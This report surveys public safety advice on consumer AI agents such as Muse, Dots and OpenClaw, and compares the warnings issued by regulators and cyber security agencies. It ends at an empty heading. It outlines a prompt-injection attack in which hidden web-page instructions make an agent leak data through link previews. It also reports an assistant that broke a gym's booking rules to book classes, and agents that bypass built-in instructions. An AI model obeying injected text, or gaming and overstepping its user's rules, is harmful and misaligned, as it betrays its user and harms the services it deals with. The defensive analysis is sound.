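# Public advice on AI safety and the risks of autonomous AI agents

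## How an AI agent acts for its user, and what safety advice has to do

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out through other software, such as email, files, a web browser or a payment account. A chatbot answers in text or images and leaves any action to the person who asked. Governments, online safety regulators, privacy authorities and non-profit groups wrote much of their public advice on using AI safely with chatbots in mind. The main dangers of a chatbot are wrong answers, users giving away too much about themselves, and scams. An agent brings those dangers too, but it can also send a message, spend money or delete a file before its user knows about it.

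SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* uses email to show the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot can help someone draft a reply to a colleague, while an agent can, at least in theory, read the colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

The same mistake does more harm when an agent makes it than when a chatbot does. AARP, a US non-profit organisation for older people, recounts how Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A user could have ignored a chatbot's recommendation to buy those eggs, but Operator had already bought them.

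### How many people use agents

Agents for ordinary consumers spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September. On 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. An estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), is consistent with Zuckerberg's total.

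People can set up an agent without using it. A few weeks after the launch, internal Meta data showed more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million using it in some way, as The Information reported in *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for people paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20, and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Existing $20 subscribers pay nothing extra (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), so people who signed up for a chatbot now have an agent in the same app.

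Agent users are still a minority. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 7,675 people, 8% of US adults used agentic AI and 18% called agents a good idea. The article appeared three weeks after Muse's launch, so the share of users is probably higher by now. Chatbots are more widely used. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (June 2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that 49% of US adults used them, up from 33% two years earlier. Most people who try an agent will probably bring habits from a chatbot, and the products do little to change those habits. Muse, for example, appears as a chat window much like a text thread, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

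### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman connects an AI agent to her email, files, calendar and payment card, and types, "Plan me a weekend by the sea next month for under $600." This is an ordinary request. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Meta built Muse to book travel, among other tasks, and Zuckerberg named connecting email and calendars among its popular uses.

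*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide for organisations that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the parts of an agent as a large language model, external tools, external data sources, memory, and a workflow for planning. The language model by itself only produces text. The software around it acts on that text by taking a piece of it, such as a request for all calendar entries between two dates, and running it in another program. This is called a tool call. Whatever the other program returns goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces the next step.

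For the weekend trip, the first round might go like this:

1. The agent reads the instruction, plus anything in its memory from earlier conversations, such as a preference for trains.
2. It plans: find a free weekend, find a hotel, book the train, tell the friend who is coming along.
3. It makes a tool call to the calendar for next month's entries.
4. The result comes back. Three weekends have something in them and one is empty.
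5. It settles on the empty weekend and moves to the next step, a search of her email for hotels she has liked before. The cycle starts again from there.

After a few dozen rounds, the agent has compared hotels in a browser, opened a file to copy the user's address into a form, and reached a payment page. She may have seen a line or two of progress text.

Each round builds on the ones before it, so small errors matter a lot. The weekend may look free only because she never writes down her mother's birthday. The hotel, the train and the message to the friend would then all be for the wrong date, though each looks fine on its own. With a chatbot, she would have read a proposed itinerary, seen the date and remembered the birthday.

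The agent also reads text written by strangers, such as the owners of hotel websites. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, where the agent treats text in an email, file or web page as an instruction.

The cycle can also continue without a new request. A user can give a Dot a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, and it can flag a price rise and look for a better deal after she has closed the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Changes in other software can feed the work too. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a conversation that receives new messages from a workplace chat channel. So the woman's agent could keep checking hotel prices after the booking and find a cheaper room while she is in a meeting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe running "without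 continuous human intervention" as the purpose of agentic systems.

### Four points at which the user can change the outcome

She cannot watch the agent through every round, and there would be little point in having one if she did. But her actions can make a difference at four points.

**Granting access** comes first, before she has asked for anything. The usual rule is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs. For the trip, the agent needs to read her calendar but not to delete entries from it. Axios reports that Muse's users can grant reading and writing separately, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* points out that access to email need not include sending. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings for a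 connected app: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow everything the app supports. Access can also extend beyond the accounts she has connected individually. According to Ortiz, Dots can now use a password manager to sign in to websites.

**Giving the instruction** is the second point. "A weekend by the sea for under $600" doesn't specify whether the $600 includes the train, whether the agent may book or only suggest, or whether a non-refundable room is acceptable. A person doing this as a favour would probably ring up and ask. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the ability to accomplish underspecified objectives among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems, and they warn that ambiguous tasks can lead to unexpected behaviour.

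She could write "show me three options and book nothing". That would help, but limiting the agent's permissions is more reliable. A model usually follows the instructions it reads, but the agencies caution that agents may bypass even those their developers build in. Other software enforces permissions, so an agent with no access to her card cannot spend from it, however it interprets her instruction.

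**Approving or interrupting** happens while the agent works. When an action in ChatGPT needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. A card shows the app and the proposed action, and she can deny it or allow it once. To buy something through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, she reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with her face or fingerprint, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel checks each action the agent suggests and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user.

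Interrupting an agent is harder than approving its actions, because nothing prompts the user to interrupt. AARP notes that users of ChatGPT's agent mode can take control of the browser at any time, but that only helps if they are watching it.

Relying on user approval also has weaknesses. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. Some ChatGPT approval cards offer "Always allow" next to "Allow once", though OpenAI withholds that option from actions that need extra safety review. A user hurrying to catch a cheap train fare might tap "Always allow" thinking she is approving a single step, when she is also giving the agent permission for later actions.

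**Checking and repairing** come afterwards. Muse keeps a record of what it has done and what it plans to do. The woman might open it on Monday, see the date, and cancel the hotel if the rate allows. If she paid through ChatGPT Wallet, her card's usual protections still cover eligible disputes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The message to her friend has already been sent, so she can only send another.

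Repair also includes removing access, which is easy to leave incomplete. In ChatGPT, the user has to disconnect the account in the settings to end future access, because changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app. The email or calendar provider may also have a separate control for unlinking the account.

### Oversight and mental models

Human oversight of an agent means being able to notice an action, understand it and stop it in time. Suppose the agent is about to book a non-refundable room for the birthday weekend. The woman has to see the request on her phone, understand what it commits her to, and refuse before the hotel takes the money. Whether she understands it depends partly on what she already knows and partly on what the card shows, since a hotel name and a total will not remind her of a birthday. If she reads the record on Monday, she will notice and understand the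 booking, but too late to stop it.

Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve some or all of an agent's actions. That approval alone does not count as oversight under this definition, because the person can tap "Allow" without reading.

A user's understanding depends on what she already believes about the agent. Her mental model is her working idea of what the system does and how, and it guides her expectations and actions. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) write that people build this model by using a system, and that their earlier knowledge shapes it. They add that researchers use the term loosely and measure mental models in many different ways, so results are hard to compare. There are several kinds of mental model, and some may help with oversight more than others.

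Misunderstanding how a chatbot works often leads only to disappointment, but misunderstanding an agent can do damage. Sanchez and colleagues give an example from programming. Programmers keep a list of files that their version-control software should ignore, and often put files with passwords on it. Someone who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on that list may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company. In the weekend trip example, the woman might switch her email from "Allow all" to "Always ask" and believe she has disconnected it. She would then not look for the control that does disconnect it, and might never see anything on her screen that showed she was wrong.

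### A test for advice

To be useful to someone in her position, a piece of safety advice has to tell her something she can do at one of the four points.

"Remember that AI makes mistakes" is true, but it doesn't satisfy the first question because it doesn't name anything she can switch off, write, refuse or look up. "Watch everything the agent does" satisfies the first question but not the second, at least for an agent that keeps working after she has closed the app. "Let the agent read your email but not send from it" satisfies both if she uses Muse.

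Whether a user can follow safety advice depends on the product as well as the person. In ChatGPT, the available settings vary with the account and the app. Some people will find the permission controls under "Plugins" and others under "Apps". The option to allow all actions is missing from the account-wide menu but may appear for a single app. Wallet, which includes a fingerprint check, is available only to subscribers in the US. Advice that names a particular menu won't work for some readers, and its publisher will have to keep revising it. Following advice also takes time and attention. A user who could read forty approval cards carefully may not do so on a Friday evening when she is trying to book a train.

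## What general advice on AI warns people about

Someone who sets up an agent and then looks for safety advice will mostly find general guides to AI. These offer plenty of advice on four kinds of harm. A chatbot's answer can be wrong. Something private that the user typed can leak. Other people can use AI to deceive, as when a scammer clones a daughter's voice. A person can also become emotionally dependent on an AI companion, a chatbot designed to simulate a personal relationship. The guides offer very little advice on harm caused by the AI's own actions, such as sending a message or spending money.

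### The Gradient Institute's 11 tips

The Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026) is one of the fullest recent guides. Gradient, an Australian non-profit research group, wrote it for people who are unsure how to use chatbots and other AI tools, and last updated it on 1 July 2026. Each of its 11 tips lists things to do and things to avoid, and all but the first include real cases.

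Four of the tips are mainly about bad answers: starting with small tasks, learning where AI is reliable, verifying what it produces, and accepting responsibility for whatever one uses. Gradient recommends this checking because a language model predicts which word is likely to come next, so its false statements can be as fluent as its true ones. It cites a 60-year-old American who got bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about cutting table salt from his diet. He had to change what he ate before the advice could hurt him, so he had time to ask a doctor. Most advice about wrong answers relies on people having time to check an answer before they act on it.

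Two tips concern what people share, either by typing it or through AI features already running in their apps and devices. Two more cover scams and fake media. Another two are about relying too much on AI, and here Gradient warns about fading skills and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. The last tip covers harm to other people, through issues such as energy use, copyright and poor working conditions.

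Gradient includes agents in its opening definitions, with Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Workspace Agents among the examples. In its tip on default features, it tells readers to look for "assistants" or "agents" in software they already use, because these features can read messages, files, photos and browsing activity and may send them to the AI provider. None of its tips focuses on what an agent might do with that access.

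### Answers, private information and scams

Other publishers give much the same advice about AI answers. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Tips for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI* (2026) tells people to treat AI as "a helpful first draft" and to read and edit it before use. The German consumer federation vzbv published teaching slides, *Vertrauen ist gut* (2025), whose full title means that trust is good but an AI check is better. The cyber security agency of Baden-Württemberg, CSBW (2024), reminds readers that AI does not suit every task.

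The Government of Alberta's *Artificial intelligence consumer tips* gives specific examples of how a chatbot's answer can go wrong. A chatbot might suggest withholding payment from a contractor when the customer's contract doesn't allow it. It might correctly say that a business doesn't need a particular licence but fail to mention others it does need. The answer may also depend on how the question is worded, so "Can I eat this mushroom?" and "Is this mushroom poisonous?" may get different replies.

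Most of the advice about private information concerns what people type into AI tools. The Ohio Attorney General's *Are there privacy risks with AI use?* (2026) asks people to consider whether they would tell a stranger the same information. An expert in AARP's *6 Ways to Stay Safe in a Chatbot World* also compares a chatbot to a stranger you have just met at a shop or a bus stop. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells everyday users not to paste anything into an AI tool that they wouldn't post publicly, and suggests using placeholders such as "ACCOUNT NUMBER" when drafting letters.

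Advice from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, starts with the choice of service. Its poster *IA générative & vie privée* (2026) encourages people to compare services, use AI without an account where they can, and turn off chat history. Ohio recommends particular care with free versions, since their users may be unable to opt out of having their conversations used to train the model. But Gradient points out that some paid plans promise not to train on a customer's data and still keep it, so it could be exposed in a breach.

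Publishers disagree about how to recognise a scam. Alberta still tells people to watch for spelling mistakes and greetings like "Dear Consumer". Gradient considers those signs unreliable now that AI can write polished messages, and the Isle of Man centre also warns of scams with better spelling. Spelling mistakes are still suspicious, but people can no longer trust an email because it has none. It is safer to contact the supposed sender through a number or website found independently, which all three recommend in some form.

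### Children and emotional dependence

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, has concentrated on AI companions. In *AI chatbots and companions*, an advisory from early 2025, it warned that children could get dangerous advice about drugs, self-harm or eating disorders, and that products designed to keep them talking could become hard to leave. It also listed confusion about consent, greater vulnerability to grooming, bullying by other children, and overspending on "exclusive" features. Parents should set limits on use, help a child notice triggers such as boredom and loneliness, and reduce the time spent with a companion gradually.

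Later research suggests the concern extends beyond apps sold as companions. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety. Only 8% had ever used an AI companion, while 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Half of the assistant users had used one for personal or social reasons, including getting advice about a situation, asking health questions and talking about their feelings.

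Among children who had used either kind of tool, 20% reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common kind was a tool trying to control them in some way (13%), followed by hateful remarks about groups of people (9%). Six percent had received harmful advice. About a third had shared personal or sensitive information, including photos of themselves or friends (20%) and secrets (12%).

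These figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers recruited children through parents on an online survey panel, used quotas and weighting to match the population, and relied on what the children told them. A child hiding an AI companion from a parent might not have admitted to using one. The survey also closed on 4 March 2026, five days before new Australian codes began requiring AI services to keep age-restricted material away from under-18s. It measured children's experiences and did not test whether any advice improves them.

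The survey cannot show whether agents have harmed children, because the researchers defined assistants as chatbot tools and the harmful interactions they report are things a chatbot said or showed. They finished collecting answers about six months before Meta released Muse.

### Actions taken by the AI

eSafety seems to have no guidance on how to use an agent. The closest is a webinar summary for parents, *How AI is influencing new online risks for children and young people* (2026), which defines agentic AI in two sentences and then recommends three skills: question what you see, protect what you share, and talk about what doesn't feel right. Those are reasonable responses to a deepfake or an AI companion, but a parent would not learn from them how to stop an agent from buying something.

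eSafety's other recent material also treats AI as something that talks or makes pictures. Its *Online safety guide* (2026), published for parents in September, has a chapter called "AI and what's real online" that covers deepfakes, chatbots, companions and toys. In its directory of apps, the *ChatGPT* entry is recent enough to name GPT-6 Astra, yet describes a chatbot for brainstorming, making lists, writing and conversation. The *Claude* entry mentions a coding tool and an Excel add-on, but the only risk it singles out is use as a companion. Both entries carry a general suggestion to check an app's permissions.

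The Isle of Man centre lists prompt injection among its five key risks for everyday users, and explains that hidden instructions matter most when an AI tool is connected to files or other tools. Its practical steps include advice on what to type and how to secure accounts and smart toys, but none covers which files or tools to connect to an AI.

The table sorts eight pieces of general advice by where the harm they describe arises. "Briefly" means that a risk is mentioned only in passing, or named without advice on how to deal with it.

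| Advice | The answer | What the user shares | Deception by others | Emotional dependence | An action by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Institute, 11 tips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly |
| eSafety, companion advisory | Yes | Briefly | Briefly | Yes | No |
| eSafety, AI chapter for parents | Yes | No | Yes | Briefly | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate (2023), page on engaging with AI | Yes | Yes | Briefly | No | No |
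| Government of Alberta, consumer tips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, everyday users | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Briefly |
| Ohio Attorney General, privacy article | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AARP, six chatbot tips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some public bodies have started to discuss agents directly. Germany's federal cyber security office, the BSI, devoted an episode of its podcast on everyday security to them. In France, the national advisory council CIANum warned in a July 2026 note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, that agents weaken users' control over where their personal data goes.

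### Why these bodies warn about these harms

The gap is easier to understand given what each body can act on. eSafety enforces Australia's Online Safety Act and takes reports of serious online abuse and of illegal or restricted content. In a 2023 release, *New recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, it described its first reports of students using the technology to make sexually explicit content and bully other students. Its powers over AI companies also concern content. According to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, companies that break the codes on harmful material may face civil penalties of up to A$54.6 million. A family would have little reason to report an agent that booked a hotel for the wrong weekend to eSafety, because the mistake involves no such material.

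Alberta based its tips on its Consumer Protection Act, under which a business can be responsible if it uses AI that misleads a customer. A business is not responsible for mistakes that come from someone else's use of AI. This matters for agents because the customer, not the business, is using the AI. If a customer's agent misreads a hotel's cancellation terms, the hotel probably hasn't misled the customer. Alberta doesn't discuss whether the company that sold the agent would be responsible.

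Privacy authorities work with laws about personal data, so the CNIL and South Korea's privacy regulator made their joint poster about data. In its announcement, *Generative AI and privacy* (2026), the CNIL states that the aim is to protect users' and teenagers' personal data. Ohio's attorney general, who wants people to report scams and unfair business practices, similarly writes about companies collecting information. Gradient has no law to enforce, which may be why its guide also covers copyright and water use.

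Some of the gap also exists because the advice is old. The Australian Signals Directorate published its page on AI in November 2023 and hasn't updated it since. The page advises individuals to ask whether the system has a good reputation, whether they need to share the information, how the system will use it, and what they can do to make sure the output is accurate and appropriate. These questions covered chatbots reasonably well, but they leave out what an agent can do. The same agency has since helped write a detailed guide to agents for organisations.

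### Habits that carry over to agents

Gradient's first tip, probably its most useful for a new agent user, is to choose low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to verify and "easy to undo if wrong". The woman could begin by asking her agent to list her free weekends, which she can compare with her calendar. Next she might let it reserve a room with free cancellation. A non-refundable room would be unsuitable because the booking is not easy to undo, even if she can check every detail.

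Gradient also tells readers to make the final decision themselves when it matters a lot and would be hard to undo. This takes only self-restraint with a chatbot, but someone using an agent has to arrange it beforehand, by withholding access to their card or requiring approval for every payment. The principle still applies to agents, but Gradient doesn't explain how to follow it.

The advice to check which AI features are already running also applies to agents, since it leads people to the settings where they grant access. But they need to look for more than Gradient mentions, because someone who checks only what a feature can read may miss that it can also send or delete. Opting out isn't always possible. Gradient notes that Meta does not let Australian users opt out of Meta AI in its services.

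Some of the eSafety advice that applies best to AI agents is in its chapter on games. It tells parents to agree on spending rules, use controls to manage purchases and communication, and avoid saving payment details. An agent without a saved card is less likely to spend money by mistake. eSafety wrote this about children and in-game purchases, and its AI chapter has nothing similar.

### Habits that can mislead

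The most common general advice is to check the output, but with agents the check often comes too late. Thinking of AI output as a "first draft", as North Carolina suggests, works well for an email that a chatbot has written, because the user still has to send it. If an agent has permission to send, the recipient may read the email before the user does. She may find the mistake afterwards, and can sometimes repair it, but she can check first only if she asks for a draft or the product stops for approval. eSafety's "Stop, Think, Check" has the same weakness when the agent does the clicking, because it begins with the user pausing before she clicks, shares or replies.

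Keeping personal information out of prompts can give users a false sense of security. If a user has connected her whole mailbox to an agent, it can read years of medical letters and bank notices even if she types only "Plan me a weekend by the sea". Ohio's advice warns that Google's Gemini may draw on a user's Gmail account, but its main test is still whether you would tell a stranger what you type. A user of an agent also has to ask whether she would give a stranger access to her accounts. The Isle of Man's placeholders don't help much either, because an agent needs a real name and card number to book a hotel.

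Other recommended habits depend on a conversation having no effects outside the chat. Ohio suggests deleting an old chat after second thoughts, but this won't recall a message that an agent has sent. Limiting time with a companion chatbot may reduce dependence on it, but an agent can keep working after its user closes the app. Gradient recommends starting a fresh conversation to see whether a chatbot gives the same advice twice. That is a sensible way to test an opinion about standing desks, but an agent that is free to make bookings may reserve a second hotel room if a user repeats a request.

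## What advice written for agents tells people to do

In 2026 several governments and privacy authorities published warnings specifically about agents, many of them in response to OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems*. It started as a hobby project. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls it an experimental system that had no extensive security testing before its release.

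Much of the alarm comes from how OpenClaw works. It has the privileges of the user account that installs it, so it can open every file the owner can unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which walls a program off from the rest of the computer. Users also give it new abilities by downloading "skills", files of instructions and code, from public marketplaces such as ClawHub. IMDA cites scans by the firm Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated "high" severity.

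Whoever installs OpenClaw also has to secure it. IMDA expects users to "implement appropriate guardrails themselves". The warnings about OpenClaw apply only partly to people who use Muse or a Dot, because Meta or OpenAI runs the software and fixes its flaws.

### Warnings about a dangerous product

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, warned users and organisations about OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on 12 February 2026. The Dutch trade site Security Management reports that the AP cited security specialists who compare this type of agent to a Trojan horse. The AP asked people not to use such agents on any system that holds confidential data, such as access codes, bookkeeping, private documents or identity papers. It also asked parents to check whether their children were running one at home.

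This advice is clear but demanding. Most family laptops hold private documents, so a household that followed the advice would need a second computer or have to do without OpenClaw, which may be what the AP intended.

A warning about one type of product can also falsely reassure people who use another. Someone with a Muse account could read about "experimental" open-source systems and decide that the warning is for hobbyists. The AP also described hidden commands in ordinary-looking websites, emails and chat messages, which attackers can use to take over linked accounts. Any agent that reads email may come across these commands, whichever company made it.

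China's computer emergency team, CNCERT, criticised OpenClaw's weak default settings and high-level permissions. Its Thai counterpart summarised the warning in ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), which explains one attack in detail:

1. An attacker hides instructions in a web page.
2. A user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent follows the instructions and writes a link that contains some of the user's private data, such as a username.
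4. A chat app such as Telegram automatically fetches a preview of the link, which delivers the data to the attacker.

The page recommends running the agent in isolation, closing its management ports to the public internet, and downloading add-ons only from trusted sources. Advice about suspicious links would not help, because nobody has to click on anything.

In late March, a Chinese standards committee issued draft guidelines with separate advice for individuals and enterprises. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the advice for individuals, which is to keep OpenClaw off their everyday devices, use only approved plug-ins, limit its permissions, approve high-risk actions by hand and cap its resource use. The guidelines also advise them to encrypt stored credentials and add safeguards against prompt injection, which is a lot to expect of a casual user.

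Singapore published two pieces of advice on OpenClaw in May. IMDA's case study is long and technical, but it gives individuals one simple rule against using OpenClaw for financial transactions or for handling sensitive personal data. Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) drew on it for a shorter notice, *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), with separate lists for individuals and organisations. It advises individuals to keep passwords and financial records out of the agent's reach, install skills only from trusted sources, and choose points at which a person must approve the next step, especially before irreversible actions.

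### Warnings about too much access

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD, 2026) also named OpenClaw in an alert on 16 March, but focused on how much an agent can access. The commissioner told organisations and the public that agents generally have more access by default than chatbots do, including to files, emails, account credentials and saved browser data. An agent could expose that data, or misread a command and delete all of a user's emails.

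The alert advises users to give an agent only the access a task needs and to avoid granting it administrator rights. It also suggests that they consider keeping the final say over decisions that could significantly affect someone. It explains that an agent can delete a user's mail by mistake, but it doesn't cover hidden instructions in emails or web pages, which a stranger could use to make the agent delete mail.

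An undated page on assistants and agents from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre covers both dangers without tying them to a product. It says that anyone who connects an assistant to email, a calendar, storage, shopping or a smart home is at risk. It also describes "denial of wallet", a danger the other warnings mostly leave out, in which an agent stuck in a loop keeps calling other software and runs up a large bill.

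Its advice is less suited to those people. It recommends that someone "train users", restrict who can enable plug-ins, and keep an inventory of the ones in use, but in most homes that person would also be the user.

### A warning about an agent's own behaviour

On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice after an AI assistant broke a gym's booking rules to get its user into classes. No attacker was involved. ASD used the case to explain specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user wanted.

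ASD's notice lists "Individuals & families" first among its audiences. ASD tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and to have a person review, approve and monitor what they do. ASD adds that this human oversight matters most when an agent may deal with other people or outside services.

Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, so someone following the first instruction could easily have given an agent the same job. The second and third instructions would have helped more, but only if the agent had paused before changing the booking system and described the change honestly and clearly.

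ASD took the low-risk rule almost unchanged from the guidance for organisations that it wrote with its partners in May. A family has to guess what counts as low-risk because, unlike an organisation, it has no security team to ask. ASD said it would release more guidance for individuals on using AI securely.

### Advice for users of consumer agents

Two fuller guides for individuals came out in the autumn, after Meta and OpenAI had launched their agents. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published its ten-point guide, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, on 27 October. It starts with five questions to ask before delegating a task: what the agent can see, what it can remember, what it can do in the user's name, where it sends data, and whether anyone else is affected.

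These questions work for any product, and each leads to something the user can look up or change. The guide distinguishes reading from sending, changing or deleting, and says that a user who accepts every permission out of tiredness is not in control. It suggests limiting an agent to one folder or one calendar. If the product doesn't allow that, the user should consider whether the task is worth connecting the whole service. She should recheck her connections whenever the agent gains new features, since an old permission may then allow more than it did before.

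*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) advises users to turn on confirmation for sending, sharing, deleting, paying and accepting terms. *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports the AEPD's related advice against giving agents permanent authorisations. The AEPD also warns that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and disconnecting an app have different effects, and that asking the agent to forget something does none of these.

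The AEPD says that no measure completely removes the risk of hidden instructions. It advises against tasks that combine reading untrusted content, access to private data, and the ability to act. This is good advice, but following it strictly would rule out much of what people want from an agent. Hennis notes that a typical inbox assistant combines all three.

The AEPD recommends assistants that process data on the user's own device. Someone who remembers only that advice might choose OpenClaw because it runs on the user's own computer. But the AP warned that running locally does not make OpenClaw safe, and IMDA explains that it usually sends messages and files to an outside company's model. The AEPD does also tell readers to distrust agents of unknown origin and those that ask for access to a whole device.

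Singapore's advice moved from general use of generative AI to personal agents in just over three months. On 28 July, CSA and IMDA issued *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it covered three areas: protecting personal information, verifying AI content, and keeping healthy boundaries with AI systems. This was much like the general advice on chatbots. Meta brought Muse to Singapore on 27 October. Ten days later, CSA, IMDA and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) published *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026), which is only about personal agents.

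*Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore agencies tell users to connect only the accounts they need and to start with a less sensitive one, such as a secondary email account. The agencies advise keeping banking, government and healthcare accounts disconnected. They also suggest receiving one-time passwords at a separate email address, because an agent that can read an inbox may also be able to read the passwords sent to it.

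The agencies advise users to require approval for actions with serious consequences, such as sending messages or deleting files, and to choose one-time approval over "always allow". They also warn against relying only on instructions typed into the chat, because an agent may not follow them consistently. They recommend setting limits in the agent's settings and those of the services it connects to.

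If the woman planning her weekend by the sea followed this advice, she would give the agent read-only access to her calendar, connect a secondary email account, and keep her card details to herself. The agent could still find a free weekend and compare hotels, but it could not look up hotels she had liked before, because those confirmations are in her main inbox. She would also have to pay for the room herself, which would take a few extra minutes but give her another chance to check the date.

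The advisory is less convincing when it tells users to monitor agents as they browse, because the agencies acknowledge that some agents keep working in the background. Their other advice on hidden instructions, to limit what the agent can see or do, doesn't depend on anyone watching.

Advice written for agents is strongest on what to do when something goes wrong. It tells users to stop the agent, disconnect the affected accounts, and look for changes they didn't make, including new email forwarding rules. These rules are easy to miss and could keep sending copies of a user's mail to an attacker after the agent is disconnected. Users are also told to save the activity records before deleting suspicious memories or add-ons, and to tell anyone affected. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) adds that they should change their passwords, and lists a 24-hour scam helpline.

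The agencies also ask users to think about other people, since an agent that reads a user's messages also reads what friends and family wrote. They advise users to say when an agent has prepared or sent a message, and not to tell an agent to get around paywalls or login requirements. Users remain responsible for how they use their agents and may be legally liable for what the agents do.

EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that an annex uses Muse to illustrate the settings, and that the agencies are neither endorsing the product nor assessing its security. The agencies can revise the annex without changing the main advice.

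### How the warnings compare

The table covers only what the warnings, or published accounts of them, contain. A dash means the subject does not come up. "Described" means the danger is mentioned without an instruction for dealing with it.

| Warning | Permissions | Prompt injection | Irreversible actions | Approval | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch AP, February, in Security Management | Keep the agent off systems with confidential data | Described | – | – | Renew passwords and access codes after possible exposure |
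| PCPD, Hong Kong, March | Grant minimum access, no administrator rights | – | Mistaken deletion described | Consider keeping the final say on high-impact decisions | – |
| CNCERT, China, March, in ThaiCERT | Run the agent in isolation | Described, with data theft through link previews | – | – | – |
| Chinese draft guidelines for individuals, March, in Freshfields | Grant minimum permissions, use a separate system | Add safeguards | – | Approve high-risk actions by hand | – |
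| CSA, Singapore, list for individuals, May | Use a least-privileged account, keep sensitive data out of reach | – | Require approval first | Choose checkpoints, enforced by the system if possible | – |
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, undated | Grant minimum tools, read-only where possible | Treat outside content as untrusted | Require approval first | Require explicit approval for high-impact actions | Plan a response, replace access tokens, review access |
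| ASD, Australia, August | Avoid broad or unrestricted access | – | Described | Review, approve and monitor actions | – |
| AEPD, Spain, October, with later points from Hennis | Grant read-only access to one folder or calendar | Avoid mixing untrusted content, private data and the ability to act | Confirm deletions and payments, prefer agents whose changes can be undone | Turn on confirmation, avoid "always allow" | Learn beforehand how to stop the agent and revoke access |
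| Singapore agencies, November, in Lee | Connect only necessary accounts, leave out banking, government and healthcare | Limit what the agent can see or do | Require approval before deleting files or sending messages | Choose one-time approval | Stop, disconnect, check for changes, save records |

All nine warnings tell people to restrict the agent's access in some way. This is probably the best instruction to agree on, because it helps against both attackers and mistakes, and the user can follow it before the agent does anything.

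Recovery gets the least attention. Five of the nine sources give no advice on it, although several of those five describe agents leaking or deleting data. Someone who discovers that their agent has emailed the wrong people would not learn what to do next from most of the earlier warnings.

Only the AEPD suggests that people choosing an agent consider whether it can undo its changes. This ability could help a user who approved something too quickly. The advice mentions irreversible actions more often, but usually as a reason to require approval.

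### What organisations are told

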